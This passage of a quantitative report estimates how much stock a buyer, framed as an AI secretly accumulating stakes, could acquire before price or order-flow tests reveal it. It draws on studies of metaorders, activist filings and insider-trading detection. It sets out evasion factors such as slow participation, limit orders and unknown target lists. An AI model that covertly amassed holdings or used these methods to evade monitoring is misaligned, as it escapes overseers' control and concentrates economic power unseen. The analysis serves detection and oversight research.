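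Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 announced metaorders with 4.3 million unannounced ones. Their data covered trades from July 2025 to March 2026 in 199 perpetual futures, which are contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. They reconstructed each unannounced metaorder from consecutive trades that the same account made in the same direction, less than 30 minutes apart.

Announced orders moved the price by about 10 basis points (0.10%) less during execution than comparable unannounced ones, and by about 5 basis points less afterwards. The average unannounced order had moved the price by 16.4 basis points when it ended, so these differences are large. Barone and Lillo found little sign that anyone traded ahead of announced orders. Once an order was public, other traders did slightly less of their trading in the same direction as the order.

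Since traders decide whether to announce their orders, the difference may partly reflect who announces and which orders they choose. About 93% of the unannounced metaorders came from traders who never announced any. Among traders who announced some metaorders but not others, the lasting impact was still about 7 basis points smaller for the announced ones, so the difference isn't simply between types of trader. But a trader with valuable information could announce only the orders that don't depend on it.

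Traders placing unannounced orders executed 17% of the total in the first twentieth of an order's duration and 18% in the last, where a steady pace would give 5% in each. This pattern resembles the low-cost but conspicuous schedules in the previous section, so many traders seem to care more about cost than secrecy. When unannounced orders lasted more than 23 minutes, the displayed order book gradually tilted toward the side that would fill them. Barone and Lillo think the market probably learned of these orders from repeated trades by the same account, which Hyperliquid makes public. On an exchange that hides account codes, other traders would have less evidence of such orders.

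Price impact on Hyperliquid fits the square-root law poorly. The exponent for announced orders was about 0.32, and the impact of unannounced orders levelled off at large sizes. This may be partly because most trading in these contracts takes place on larger exchanges. The exact exponent measured in Tokyo doesn't necessarily hold in other markets.

### After the buying stops

If the price falls back once a buyer has finished, anyone who checks later will find less evidence of the buying. Early studies suggested that about two thirds of the impact remains. One argument for this figure is that under the square-root law, the price rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the average price the buyer pays is two thirds of the way from the starting price to the peak. If the price then settles at that average, neither the buyer nor the sellers have gained at the other's expense.

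Later data suggest that the price keeps reverting beyond that point. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci et al., 2019) examined a large database of orders by US institutional investors. About four fifths of the impact remained at the close of the next day and about half after 50 days. The long-run figure is very uncertain because the original impact is often well below 1%, while random movement over 50 days has a standard deviation of about 18% for a share with a daily volatility of 2.5%.

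A single order may leave behind less than half of its impact. A fund that buys today often buys again tomorrow, and its later purchases hold the price up. In an earlier paper, also called *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014), Brokmann and colleagues used CFM's records to remove the effects of the firm's other orders and of the price changes it had predicted. The remaining impact, measured over ten days, was consistent with a decay to zero.

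Bucci and colleagues suggest that these results can be reconciled by separating informed from uninformed investors. An informed investor pushes the price toward its correct level, where it stays, while an uninformed investor's impact eventually disappears, so averaging over both makes the impact look partly permanent. On this view, an AI with no special knowledge would raise the price only temporarily, and a supervisor who compared prices from before the purchase with prices several months later might find no difference. However, *Market Impact* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about how to define lasting impact and whether it reflects information or a mechanical process.

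### Orders that last for months

The purchase in the first section is far outside the range of these data. The orders that Tóth and colleagues used ranged from a few hundredths of a per cent to a few per cent of a day's volume. A 5% stake amounts to ten days' volume, a few hundred times their largest order. Sato and Kanazawa ended every metaorder at the close of trading, so an investor who bought steadily for 100 days would appear as at least 100 separate metaorders. Barone and Lillo excluded orders longer than 24 hours.

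Theory suggests that long orders behave differently. Tóth and colleagues estimate that hidden intentions to buy and sell last a few days on average. In the model in *Market impact with multi-timescale liquidity* (2017), an order that takes much longer than that has a permanent impact proportional to the quantity bought. By the time the buyer finishes, the traders who remembered the old price have left, and those still trading treat the new one as normal. *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) found something similar in simulated markets, where a permanent and proportional part of the impact dominated once an order lasted long enough.

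If these models are right, a purchase ten times as large would raise the price ten times as much, while the square-root law implies only 3.2 times. Using the law for a programme lasting months would therefore understate a large buyer's visibility. Yet permanent impact is hard to reconcile with CFM's evidence that the effect of uninformed orders disappears. Data on months-long purchases by investors known to be uninformed could resolve this conflict, but the published studies mostly cover orders completed within a day.

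### Buying the whole market

An AI could also buy shares in every company at once. Investors who sell one company's shares can buy shares in a similar company. But if someone buys the whole market, the sellers as a group must hold more cash or bonds, and many funds have rules about how much of their money stays in shares.

Standard economic models imply that a government fund that bought 10% of the US stock market would raise prices by less than 1%, according to Koijen (2022) in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets*. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimated a far larger effect. They isolated changes in large investors' holdings that common economic conditions didn't explain, and compared these with movements in share prices. They found that each dollar invested in the stock market raised its total value by about $5. At that rate, buying 10%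 of the market would raise prices by about 50%.

Bouchaud derives a smaller but still substantial figure from the theory of hidden buying and selling intentions. He predicts that a dollar spent on a company's shares adds about one dollar to its market value, and somewhat more if the shares are volatile or trade rarely. With a multiplier of one, buying 5% of the company in the first section would raise its share price by about 5%.

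Economists mainly disagree about what such multipliers measure. Gabaix and Koijen attribute the high value to investors who respond only weakly to prices, but van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that a high value doesn't imply a weak response. People buy shares partly to resell them, so their response to a higher price depends on how long they expect it to last. Suppose the US central bank credibly promises to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. After the initial jump, the asset's expected return until the end of the programme is the same as before, so investors have no reason to sell it. A researcher would wrongly conclude that they don't respond to prices, although they would sell quickly just before the support ended. If a price change lasts two years on average and investors can trade daily, the usual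 method measures only 1/730 of their true sensitivity.

In these three economists' own model, a permanent purchase can still have a multiplier of about 2 or more, even when investors are highly responsive to prices. Hartzmark and Solomon (2025), in *Market-Wide Predictable Price Pressure*, found a similar value using dividends. Companies announce dividends weeks in advance, so the payments contain no news, but shareholders reinvest some of the money when it arrives. Market returns were higher on days with large payments, which implied a multiplier of 1.9.

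*Expectations and Inelastic Markets* (Bastianello, 2026) notes that investors who know about a purchase may revise what they expect to get for their shares later, which changes how much they are willing to hold. A hidden purchase can affect their expectations only through the price, so the paper considers unobserved flows a better guide to how investors respond to prices. Investors who treat a higher price as good news are also less willing to sell, so a hidden purchase could raise prices more than it would if investors ignored that signal.

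Even with a multiplier of 5, an AI secretly buying shares across the whole market would not be easy to detect. If all shares together were worth $50 trillion, an inflow of $50 billion would raise prices by 0.5% with that multiplier and by 0.19% with Hartzmark and Solomon's. Broad share indices often move that much in a day. The multiplier also applies only to money from outside the stock market, so an AI that already managed a large share portfolio could sell one company's shares and buy another's without bringing in new money.

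## A calculation of how much could be bought before the price shows it

The square-root law gives the price rise that a purchase causes, but whether anyone can see that rise depends on how much the price moves for other reasons. The calculation below compares the two. It uses measurements from published studies, but the calculation itself is original.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose a buyer trades at a participation rate of φ for T days, in a share with a daily volume of V. It buys Q = φVT in total, and the square-root law then gives

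price impact = Yσ√(φT)

The price also moves at random. If each day's change is independent of the last, the random movement over T days has a standard deviation of σ√T. Dividing one by the other gives

signal-to-noise ratio = Yσ√(φT) / σ√T = Y√φ

Volatility and time both cancel out when the buyer's effect on the price is compared with typical random movement. A buyer that continues at the same rate for four times as long pushes the price twice as far, but the typical random movement also doubles. Waiting for more price data therefore doesn't make the buyer easier to detect.

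With a Y of 0.84, the average across the Tokyo stocks, the ratio is 0.08 at a participation rate of 1% and 0.27 at 10%. Statisticians usually want a ratio of 2 or 3 before they take a signal seriously. If price changes follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a ratio above 2 about 2.3% of the time and above 3 about 0.13% of the time. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no buyer would catch the 10% buyer only about 8% of the time.

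### A 5% stake in a $50 billion company

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, $500 million of its shares trade each day, and its daily volatility is 2%. It trades twice as actively for its size as the company in the first section. A 5% stake costs $2.5 billion, or five days' volume. Buying it at 10% of daily volume takes 50 trading days and raises the price by 0.84 × 2% × √5, or about 3.8%. Random price movement over those 50 days has a standard deviation of about 14%.

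At a participation rate of 1%, the same stake takes 500 trading days, or about two years. The price impact is still 3.8%, but the random movement is now about 45%.

The price impact affects the buyer's budget more than its secrecy. On average the buyer pays about 2.5% more than the starting price, or two thirds of the final rise, which adds $63 million to the cost.

This comparison uses only the first and last prices. Because the square-root law implies that the price rises fastest at the beginning, an observer who knew the start date could give the early days more weight. The best possible weights raise the ratio for the 50-day purchase from 0.27 to 0.37, which is still far too low to reveal the purchase.

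### How much depends on the assumptions

The Tokyo figure of 0.84 for Y becomes about 1.3 when volatility is measured as a standard deviation, as it is here. Sato and Kanazawa also calculated Y separately for each active trader, and the average was 1.5, or about 2.4 after the same conversion. Even with a Y of 2.4, a 10% buyer's ratio is only 0.76.

A different law of impact would change the result more. In some models of months-long orders, impact is permanent and proportional to the quantity bought. If buying one day's volume moves the price by 0.84σ, as under the square-root law, but buying ten days' volume moves it ten times as far, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes 0.84φ√T, which does grow with time. For the 5% stake bought over 50 days, the price rises by 8.4% and the ratio is 0.59.

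At a participation rate of 10%, this ratio reaches 3 only after about 1,276 days. Reaching it would require buying 128 days' volume, but the company's shares amount to only 100 days' volume, so the buyer would run out of shares first. An observer who accepted a ratio of 2 would have to wait 567 days, and by then the buyer would hold 57% of the company.

A faster buyer does worse under this law. At a participation rate of 25%, the ratio reaches 3 after about 204 days, when the buyer has bought 51% of the company. Other traders would probably notice the orders themselves if one buyer accounted for a quarter of all trading for most of a year, whatever the price did.

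An observer can also reduce the noise by subtracting the movement of the whole market, which affects most shares at once. If the market accounts for half of a share's price variance, removing it multiplies the ratio by 1.41, from 0.27 to 0.38 for the 10% buyer. To reach 3, the observer would have to explain over 99% of the variance, which no one can do, even after the fact.

### Many companies at once

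Averaging over many purchases is more promising. If a buyer accumulates shares in N companies at the same participation rate, and their random price movements are independent, averaging reduces the noise but not the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes Y√(φN). With a Y of 0.84, it reaches 3 with 128 companies at a participation rate of 10%, or 1,276 companies at 1%. The required number of companies is inversely proportional to the square of Y, so it is sensitive to the uncertainty about Y.

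| Y | Ratio for one company at 10% | Companies needed at 10% | Companies needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Vasaikar, Apple, corrected for bias) | 0.11 | 779 | 7,786 |
| 0.84 (Tokyo stocks, as published) | 0.27 | 128 | 1,276 |
| 1.3 (Tokyo stocks, converted) | 0.41 | 54 | 533 |
| 2.4 (Tokyo traders, converted) | 0.76 | 16 | 157 |

The United States had 5,541 listed companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Research Quarterly* (2026), published by the securities industry association SIFMA. At the lowest value of Y, a 1% buyer could therefore own shares in all of them without the test reaching 3.

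The pooled test also requires share prices to move independently, and they don't. Even if the observer removes the market's movement and other obvious common influences, a remaining average correlation of 0.01 between pairs of shares would stop the noise from cancelling completely. With a Y of 0.84, the ratio for a 10% buyer then can't exceed 2.7, however many companies it buys. If the AI buys most of the market, removing common movements also removes part of the effect of its own purchases.

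Knowing which companies to test is probably harder still. An observer who suspected a particular AI and had a list of 128 companies it might have bought, with dates, could run the pooled test. Without the list, the observer might average over all 5,541 companies. The 5,413 that the AI hadn't bought would add noise but no signal, and the ratio would fall from 3 to about 0.46.

Spreading the money more thinly does not help the buyer against an observer who has the list. If the buyer divides the same daily budget among four times as many similar companies, its participation rate in each falls to a quarter and, under the square-root law, its ratio in each falls by half. But the observer can average over four times as many companies, which doubles the pooled ratio and exactly cancels the reduction.

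### Why order flow is a better signal

Researchers usually summarise a day's order flow as an imbalance: purchases minus sales, divided by total volume. They count a trade as a purchase if the buyer initiated it with a market order, and as a sale if the seller did. A buyer that uses only market orders and has a participation rate of φ adds about φ to the imbalance every day. After T days it has added φT. If everyone else's daily imbalance has a standard deviation of s and is independent from day to day, the noise is s√T, and

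signal-to-noise ratio = φ√T / s

Unlike the ratio for prices, this one grows for as long as the buying continues.

Two studies of US shares give similar values for s. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) puts the standard deviation of the daily volume imbalance at about 0.1, based on trades in around 1,600 stocks from 2011 to 2018. *Trade Co-occurrence, Trade Flow Decomposition, and Conditional Order Imbalance in Equity Markets* (2022) gives 0.116 for 457 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange from 2017 to 2019, counting trades instead of shares.

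These values are much larger than random trading would produce. The 457 stocks averaged 3,378 trades a day each. If every trade were equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, s would be only 0.017, and a 10% buyer would have a ratio of almost 6 after one day. With the measured s of 0.116, the ratio is 0.9. So for ordinary US shares, the first section was too optimistic in suggesting that such a buyer might stand out on its first day.

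With an s of 0.1, a buyer with a 10% participation rate still reaches a ratio of 3 after only nine days, when it has acquired 0.9% of the $50 billion company. With an s of 0.116, it takes 13 days. At a 1% participation rate, the buyer reaches 3 after 900 to 1,200 days, when it has acquired 9% to 12% of the company. Buying more slowly therefore lets a buyer acquire more before the test detects it, in inverse proportion to its participation rate.

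The 2022 study also found that the day's imbalance explained only about 7% of the variance in same-day returns after subtracting the market's movement, a correlation of about 0.27, so little can be inferred about the imbalance from the price. On a day when net purchases were 10% of the volume, the price would on average be about 0.23 standard deviations higher, close to the 0.27 standard deviations that the square-root law gives for a 10% buyer. This agreement gives the law some support, but news can cause both the buying and the price rise, so the regression doesn't isolate the effect of trading.

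### Persistent imbalances

The order-flow formula assumes that each day's imbalance is independent of the next day's, but other investors' split orders make imbalances persist. In the 2022 study, the correlation between consecutive days' imbalances averaged 0.27. Volpati and colleagues found that the correlation fades slowly, in proportion to the number of days raised to the power −0.8. At that rate, it is still about 0.01 after 50 days. These small correlations are numerous and all have the same sign.

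Together, the two measurements imply that the noise grows roughly with T to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5. A 10% buyer then takes about 27 days to reach a ratio of 3 if s is 0.1, and about 40 days if s is 0.116. Persistence delays detection of a fast buyer by a few weeks and makes a slow buyer almost impossible to detect. After 500 days, the 1% buyer has a 5% stake and a ratio of 0.9, compared with 2.2 if the days were independent. It would need about 12,000 days, or 48 years, to reach 3. That figure extrapolates far beyond the seven years of data, so it shows only that the test is useless against such a buyer.

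Searching every company also requires a stricter threshold. A threshold of 3 applied to 5,541 companies would produce seven or eight false alarms each time, even if the imbalances followed a bell curve. Raising the threshold to 4 would nearly eliminate them. But with an s of 0.1, a 10% buyer would then stay below the threshold for about 59 days, long enough to finish buying its 5% stake.

### Limit orders

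The test weakens further when buyers use limit orders and wait for sellers to trade with them. Because the seller initiates these trades, they count as sales in the data.

Volpati and colleagues saw this effect when they looked for momentum investors, who buy shares that have recently risen. They used past prices to work out what such investors should be trading, then compared this with the actual imbalance between purchases and sales in the anonymous data. The correlation was negative, with slightly more sales when momentum investors should have been buying. The correlation was positive in a separate database that recorded whether each institution was really buying or selling. The most likely explanation is that momentum investors trade mostly through limit orders. Volpati and colleagues cite a report that one major fund manager executed 80% of its volume this way.

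So a large buyer can appear in the trade data as a slight excess of selling, and a buyer that mixes the two kinds of order might not appear at all. Its waiting orders still add to the quantity on display. In the same study, displayed bids exceeded offers when momentum investors should have been buying. An observer who combined displayed orders with trade data would therefore detect some of the buying that trade data alone don't show. A buyer that waits also risks the price rising before anyone sells to it.

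The correlations were only about 1%. Volpati and colleagues could detect them because they knew the strategy's formula in advance and pooled about 1,600 stocks over seven years. They estimate that momentum trading explains 1–2% of order flow, so they detected a buyer of roughly the size considered here. An overseer of an unknown AI would rarely have such favorable conditions. The strategy's correlation with price changes was only about 0.2%, which supports the conclusion that order flow is the better place to look.

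Professional traders may notice flows this small when they can predict them. In *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026) studied funds that buy futures after prices rise and sell after they fall. They estimate that these funds together typically make up about 0.9% of a contract's volume. The fastest strategy they studied earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.84 between 1995 and 2009, but only 0.12 since then. The losses came mainly from contracts whose minimum price step is small relative to their volatility. Kurth and colleagues argue that high-speed market makers now withdraw their offers when they foresee a run of orders in one direction, which hurts most where few offers were already waiting.

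If they are right, a participation rate of 1% does not guarantee going unnoticed. However, anyone can predict a trend-following fund's trades from past prices. Market makers could not predict the trades of an AI with its own reasons for buying this way, and would have to infer its intentions from its orders alone.

### The whole market

The same participation rates allow large purchases across the US market. SIFMA puts the total value of listed US companies at $78.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Daily trading averaged $933.5 billion in August, according to the brokerage Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026). A buyer who accounted for 1% of that volume would spend $9.3 billion a day, or about $2.4 trillion in a year of 252 trading days, which is 3% of the market's total value.

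The amount the buyer could acquire depends on how much is traded each day. At the 2025 average of $828 billion a day, which Mondo Visione reported using data from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, it would be $2.1 trillion. At the record pace of June 2026, which Rosenblatt put at $1.29 trillion a day, it would be $3.3 trillion. The daily figures appear to include trading in funds that hold shares, so these estimates probably overstate how much of the companies' own stock the buyer could get.

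For purchases on this scale, the single-company formula is too favourable to the buyer because it ignores the effect on the whole market. The market-wide multiplier gives a better limit. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) reports Gabaix and Koijen's estimate as about 5, with a range of 3 to 8 across their specifications. With a multiplier of 5, new money equal to 3% of the market's value would raise prices by 15%.

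Whole-market prices are also less noisy than those of single companies. The VIX, which measures the annualized volatility that options traders expect in large US shares over the next 30 days, averaged 16.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If volatility stayed at that level for a year, the ratio of the 15% rise to volatility would be 0.9. An observer would see that shares had done well, but they had also risen by 14.4% over the previous year without anyone suspecting a secret buyer.

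To reach a ratio of 3 within a year, the buyer would have to raise the market by 48%. The purchases needed depend on the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Share of the market bought in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0% | $4.8 trillion |
| 5 | 9.7% | $7.6 trillion |
| 3 | 16.1% | $12.7 trillion |

An observer who accepted a ratio of 2 could detect purchases two thirds as large as these. The limit is lower for a shorter purchase because random price movements are smaller over a shorter period. With a multiplier of 5, the limit at a ratio of 3 is about $2.2 trillion over a month and $480 billion in a single day.

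The multiplier could be considerably lower than 3. Bouchaud's value is about one, and it would be lower still at today's turnover, because US trading now exceeds 1% of market value a day, about twice the rate he took as typical. A lower multiplier would let an AI buy more before its buying showed in prices. But these limits are so high that an AI would almost certainly run out of money before it reached them.

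### The range of answers

The table gives the stake a buyer could hold in the $50 billion company before each test reached a ratio of 3. The order-flow ranges use values of s from 0.1 to 0.116.

| Signal | Assumption | Buyer at 10% of volume | Buyer at 1% of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Square-root law | No limit | No limit |
| Share price | Permanent, proportional impact | Whole company | Whole company |
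| Order flow | Market orders only, independent days | 0.9–1.2% | 9–12% |
| Order flow | Market orders only, persistent imbalances | 2.6–4.0% | Whole company |
| Order flow | Mostly limit orders | Possibly no limit | Possibly no limit |

The percentages depend on how actively the shares trade. In a company whose market value equals 200 days of trading volume, like the one in the first section, the order-flow stakes would be half as large. If price impact were permanent and proportional, the price would then reveal a buyer taking 10% of trading volume when it held 64% of the company, assuming it could get that far.

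Most of these figures lie outside the range of the evidence. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) found in *The "double" square-root law* that metaorders as large as 10% of daily volume were rare on the Tokyo exchange and typically took about 90 minutes. The 5% stake is 50 times that size and takes hundreds of times as long to buy. The signal-to-noise result assumes that impact doesn't depend on how long an order takes, and the evidence for that comes from these short orders, at participation rates that weren't too high.

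The formula is least reliable for a majority stake. Buying half of the $50 billion company would take 50 days' volume, so at a participation rate of 10% the purchase would last 500 trading days, or about two years. The price impact would be 12% under the square-root law and 84% if impact were permanent and proportional. Even 84% may be too low, because both estimates assume that new willing sellers keep appearing. Much of a company's daily volume comes from the same shares being traded repeatedly, and some owners hardly ever sell. As the buyer took more shares off the market, daily volume would probably fall. The buyer would then have to slow down or accept a higher participation rate, which would make its orders easier to detect.

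## Studies of investors and insiders who hid their buying

Few of the metaorders that researchers have measured approach 5% of a company, but investors do buy stakes of that size without announcing them. In the United States, anyone who passes 5% of a company's shares and may seek influence over it must then file a Schedule 13D with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing must list the date and price of every trade the investor made in the shares during the previous 60 days. Researchers can therefore check how prices moved on days when the market didn't know about the buyer.

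### Activists who bought 5% of a company

In an early version of their study, Collin-Dufresne and Fos started with 9,580 filings from 2001 to 2010 and kept the 1,725 that listed trades in ordinary shares and involved no options or other derivatives. For the version published in 2015, they extended the sample to 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010, and the main results barely changed. The figures below come from the earlier version.

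The typical filer is an activist, an investor who buys a stake to press for changes at the company. Activists count as informed traders because they know their own plans. On average, the filers held 7.68% of the company when they filed and had bought 3.8% of it in the previous 60 days. The purchases cost $25.6 million on average, but the median was only $3.3 million.

The filers bought on about 15 days in the 60-day period and accounted for roughly a quarter of the trading volume on each of those days. Averaged over all days, including days they didn't trade, their share of volume rose from about 5% to between 10% and 15% as the filing approached. At the time, the law gave them ten days to file after their stake passed 5%, a period that regulators have since shortened. Filers bought faster during those ten days, adding about 0.8% of the company on each day they traded, compared with 0.3%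 before.

One purchase in the study closely resembles the example in the first section. In spring 2012, Carl Icahn's investment firm raised its stake in Chesapeake Energy, an oil and gas company then worth about $10 billion, from 0.11% to 7.56%. The firm bought on only 18 days, averaging about 0.4% of the company a day. That would have been more than four fifths of all trading at the turnover assumed in the first section, so Chesapeake's shares were presumably trading much more actively than the example assumes. The whole stake cost $785 million, at an average of $15.68 a share. The price rose by 4.95% over the filing day and the next trading day, and it averaged about $17 in the ten days after the filing.

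Prices responded to purchases like these. Across the 1,725 filings, the shares gained about 7% more than the market in the 60 days before the filing and another 3% when it became public. The shares beat the market by an average of 0.62% on days when filers traded and lagged it by 0.04% on other days.

In any one company, a rise of 7% is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the shares have a daily volatility of 3% to 4%, which is plausible because many of the companies were small. Over 60 calendar days, or about 41 trading days, random movement then has a standard deviation of 19% to 26%, so the signal-to-noise ratio is between 0.27 and 0.36. The formula in the previous section gives 0.27 for a buyer with a participation rate of 10%, so the filings fit the square-root law reasonably well. However, part of the rise may come from other investors who had heard about the purchase. Collin-Dufresne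 and Fos had a list of companies and dates, so they could pool 1,725 cases, which multiplies the ratio by up to about 40.

Most of the price rise also came in the last ten days before the filing, when filers were about to pass 5% or had just done so (Chabakauri, Fos and Jiang, 2024, *Trading Ahead of Barbarians’ Arrival at the Gate*). Someone watching only the price would have had little evidence of the buying while the filers built most of a 5% stake.

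### How prices rose while measured impact fell

Researchers often use price impact to estimate how much informed trading is happening. In Kyle's model, for instance, more private information means a higher λ, the price change per share of net buying. Collin-Dufresne and Fos estimated λ for each day by comparing the price change in every five-minute period with the net buying in that period. It averaged 12.35 on days when filers traded and 16.85 on days when they didn't, so it was almost 30% lower on the days when it should have been higher.

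Other standard measures failed in the same way. One divides the size of the day's price change by the value of shares traded, so a high figure means a little trading moves the price a lot. It was more than 25% lower on the filers' trading days, even within the same company. Another, PIN, estimates the probability of informed trading from the numbers of purchases and sales. It was over 10% lower during the 60 days than in the same weeks of the previous year. Because PIN uses order flow and ignores prices, its drop shows that order-flow data don't automatically expose a buyer either.

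The price can rise more on a day when each share bought moves it less. Suppose net purchases of 10,000 shares usually raise a price by 0.10%, but by only 0.07% on a busy day. When no filer is buying, purchases and sales roughly cancel out over the day and the price has no particular trend. A filer who chooses the busy day and adds 60,000 shares of net buying raises the price by 0.42%, even though the impact per share is 30% lower than usual.

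Filers seem to have chosen which days to trade. They were more likely to trade when market-wide volume was high, when the market was falling, and when the company's shares were easy to trade. On days when Icahn's firm bought Chesapeake shares, the measure that divides price changes by trading value was 38% lower than on other days in the period.

In the published paper, Collin-Dufresne and Fos add a second explanation. They found that activists used limit orders, and purchases made this way are recorded as sales in trade data. A sale normally pushes the price down a little, but the filer's waiting bid absorbs it. The estimated link between order flow and price therefore weakens while the filer's holding grows.

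A third possibility is that informed trading itself makes shares easier to trade. Cornell and Sirri proposed this in 1992 after studying illegal trading before a takeover bid by the brewer Anheuser-Busch. They suggested that the insiders' purchases attracted other people who wrongly believed they were informed too. Collin-Dufresne and Fos reply that filers also respond to conditions in the whole market, which their own trades are unlikely to cause. This is a good argument that timing matters, but it doesn't rule out Cornell and Sirri's effect. Collin-Dufresne and Fos treat all volume that didn't come from the filer as uninformed, but some of it may have come from investors who had learned of or guessed at the filer's purchases.

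### Insiders whom the regulator caught

Activists are patient, and their information is fairly weak. Illegal insider traders have much stronger information and less time, so they should be easier to detect. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) covers 5,058 trades in 615 companies, drawn from 453 SEC insider trading cases. Traders with good news could expect a return of more than 40%, typically within about a week, while the same calculation gives 4.9% for Schedule 13D filers. On the days they traded, the insiders accounted for over 10% of the volume in shares and over 30% in options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price.

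Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared market signals on those days with the same signals 21 to 35 trading days earlier, after subtracting the average for similar companies. Six of the nine signals from share trading changed significantly, but only one, the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, changed in the direction that theory predicts, by widening. The bid–ask spread, the difference between the best price a buyer offers and the best a seller asks, should widen when market makers fear informed traders, but it narrowed. In the version accepted for publication, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta report that spreads were 10% lower for shares and 20% lower for options when informed investors were present. The imbalance between purchases and sales, which looked more promising than prices in the previous section, was also smaller than usual.

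Options were more informative. Trading in them was unusually heavy, and their prices implied higher future volatility. The ratio of option volume to share volume was among the most reliable signals. But nearly a third of the trades in the sample were in options, and an AI that wanted votes in a company would buy shares.

Option prices can respond even to someone who buys only shares. *Informed Trading in the Stock Market and Option Price Discovery* (2021) also examined the Schedule 13D filers and found that the volatility implied by option prices fell on days when activists were buying.

 

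The difference from the illegal insiders' cases makes sense, because a share's volatility drops by about 10% on average once an activist files, and option traders seem to anticipate the drop. But a supervisor watching implied volatility would need to know which kind of buyer to expect before deciding whether a rise or a fall was suspicious.

Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, studied 410 similar events and paid more attention to how long each trader could wait. When the news was about to come out, two measures of order flow reliably identified the days with insider trading: the size of the imbalance between purchases and sales, and how strongly the direction of one trade predicted the direction of the next. When traders had plenty of time, none of the measures worked, including spreads and λ.

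The two studies disagree about hurried traders. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that shares were easier to trade on days when insiders traded, even when the insiders had received their information within three trading days of its release and so had little time to choose a good moment. The effect came almost entirely from small companies. Ahern attributes the difference to research design, since his tests also account for the usual rise in trading before an announcement. For an AI accumulating shares, the disagreement matters less than the result for patient traders, because the AI might have no deadline.

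All of these insiders were caught. If the SEC finds cases by looking for strange market data, its cases will show such data even if most insiders cause none. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested for this using the SEC's whistleblower reward programme. Of 166 cases filed from 2011 to 2015, 37 came through the programme and so began with a person's report. Seven of the nine share signals, and all of the option signals, behaved much the same in these cases as in the other 129.

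With only 37 cases, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Ahern did find signs of bias, since spreads and price impact were related to the chance that regulators had found a case through market data. No test on prosecuted cases can cover insiders whom nobody noticed or reported. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found weaker signals when the trader had more expertise, which suggests that the most skilful insiders are harder to detect than those in these samples.

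The Schedule 13D data avoid this problem because the filers disclosed their own trades. But the data leave out investors who stopped just short of the 5% threshold and those who passed it and illegally failed to file. An AI trying to stay hidden would belong to one of those two groups.

### A detector trained on known trades

Each standard measure looks for one simple pattern, such as a higher λ. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, instead trained a machine-learning method to find patterns in trades they knew to be informed. It produces a daily score for each stock. They attribute its success to how it combines signals. For example, heavy volume on a calm day may mean something different from heavy volume on a volatile one.

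One version of the score was trained on the full 60 days of trades in Schedule 13D filings. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes a "patient" version that uses only the first 40 days, when activists buy gradually, and an "impatient" one that uses the last 20, when they hurry. Other versions were trained on trades by company insiders and by short sellers, who bet on a fall in the price.

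Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that the score rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news, when informed trading is likely. *The Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much private information about a stock would be worth on a given day. When that value was one standard deviation higher, the scores were 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations higher. The link was strongest for the impatient and short-seller versions of the score, so the result applies more to hurried traders than to an AI that buys over many months.

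A score that rises on average when someone is secretly building a stake can still be a poor alarm, because such buying is rare. Collin-Dufresne and Fos found about 173 usable filings a year, with trades on about 15 days each, or some 2,600 days of buying. A market with 5,500 listed companies has about 1.4 million company-days a year. A detector that caught 90% of the days on which filers bought and gave a false alarm on 5% of the others would produce about 30 false alarms for every correct one. Combining several days' scores for the same company would help, but trading by other informed investors could also cause a run of high scores.

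The *Data* page on Bogousslavsky's website describes the scores as a way to study how informed trading changes in a given stock over time, which is a more modest purpose than ranking thousands of companies by how suspicious their trading looks. The method was also trained only on trades by people with information or plans that would move the price. An AI that bought shares simply to hold wealth or votes might trade quite differently, and no one has a collection of such purchases to train a detector on.

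### Company insiders who bought alongside activists

Some company insiders did react to activists' purchases before the filings appeared. Chabakauri and colleagues compared the trades in Schedule 13D filings with the trades that executives, directors and other insiders had reported in their own companies. Insiders normally buy on about 0.8% of days, but they bought on about 1.5% of the days when an activist was buying. Over the whole 60-day period, insiders were 15% more likely than usual to buy on a given day and 37% less likely to sell.

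Insiders have reasons to resist an activist, who may want to replace them, and buying shares gives them more votes. They can also expect to profit when the filing raises the price. Chabakauri and colleagues suggest that insiders infer that an activist is buying by ruling out other explanations. Everyone can watch the order flow, but an executive also knows whether the company has good news coming. If someone keeps buying when there is no good news to discover, the buyer is more likely to be an activist.

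The data support this account. Insiders bought alongside activists when the company was not about to beat analysts' earnings forecasts. When it was, and the coming earnings could have explained the activists' buying, insiders showed no significant response. Executives don't have to watch the orders themselves, since firms such as Nasdaq and S&P Global sell services that look for activists in trading data.

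The timing points to a second source of information. Until 2017, US share trades took three days to settle, so ownership records changed three days after a trade. Insiders bought more than usual on the day an activist traded and, to a lesser extent, three days later. They did not do so on any other day studied, from five days before the activist's trade to five days after. If the results for different days were independent, at least one of the ten days around the trade would pass such a test by luck about 40% of the time, but it would be quite a coincidence if that were the day the records changed.

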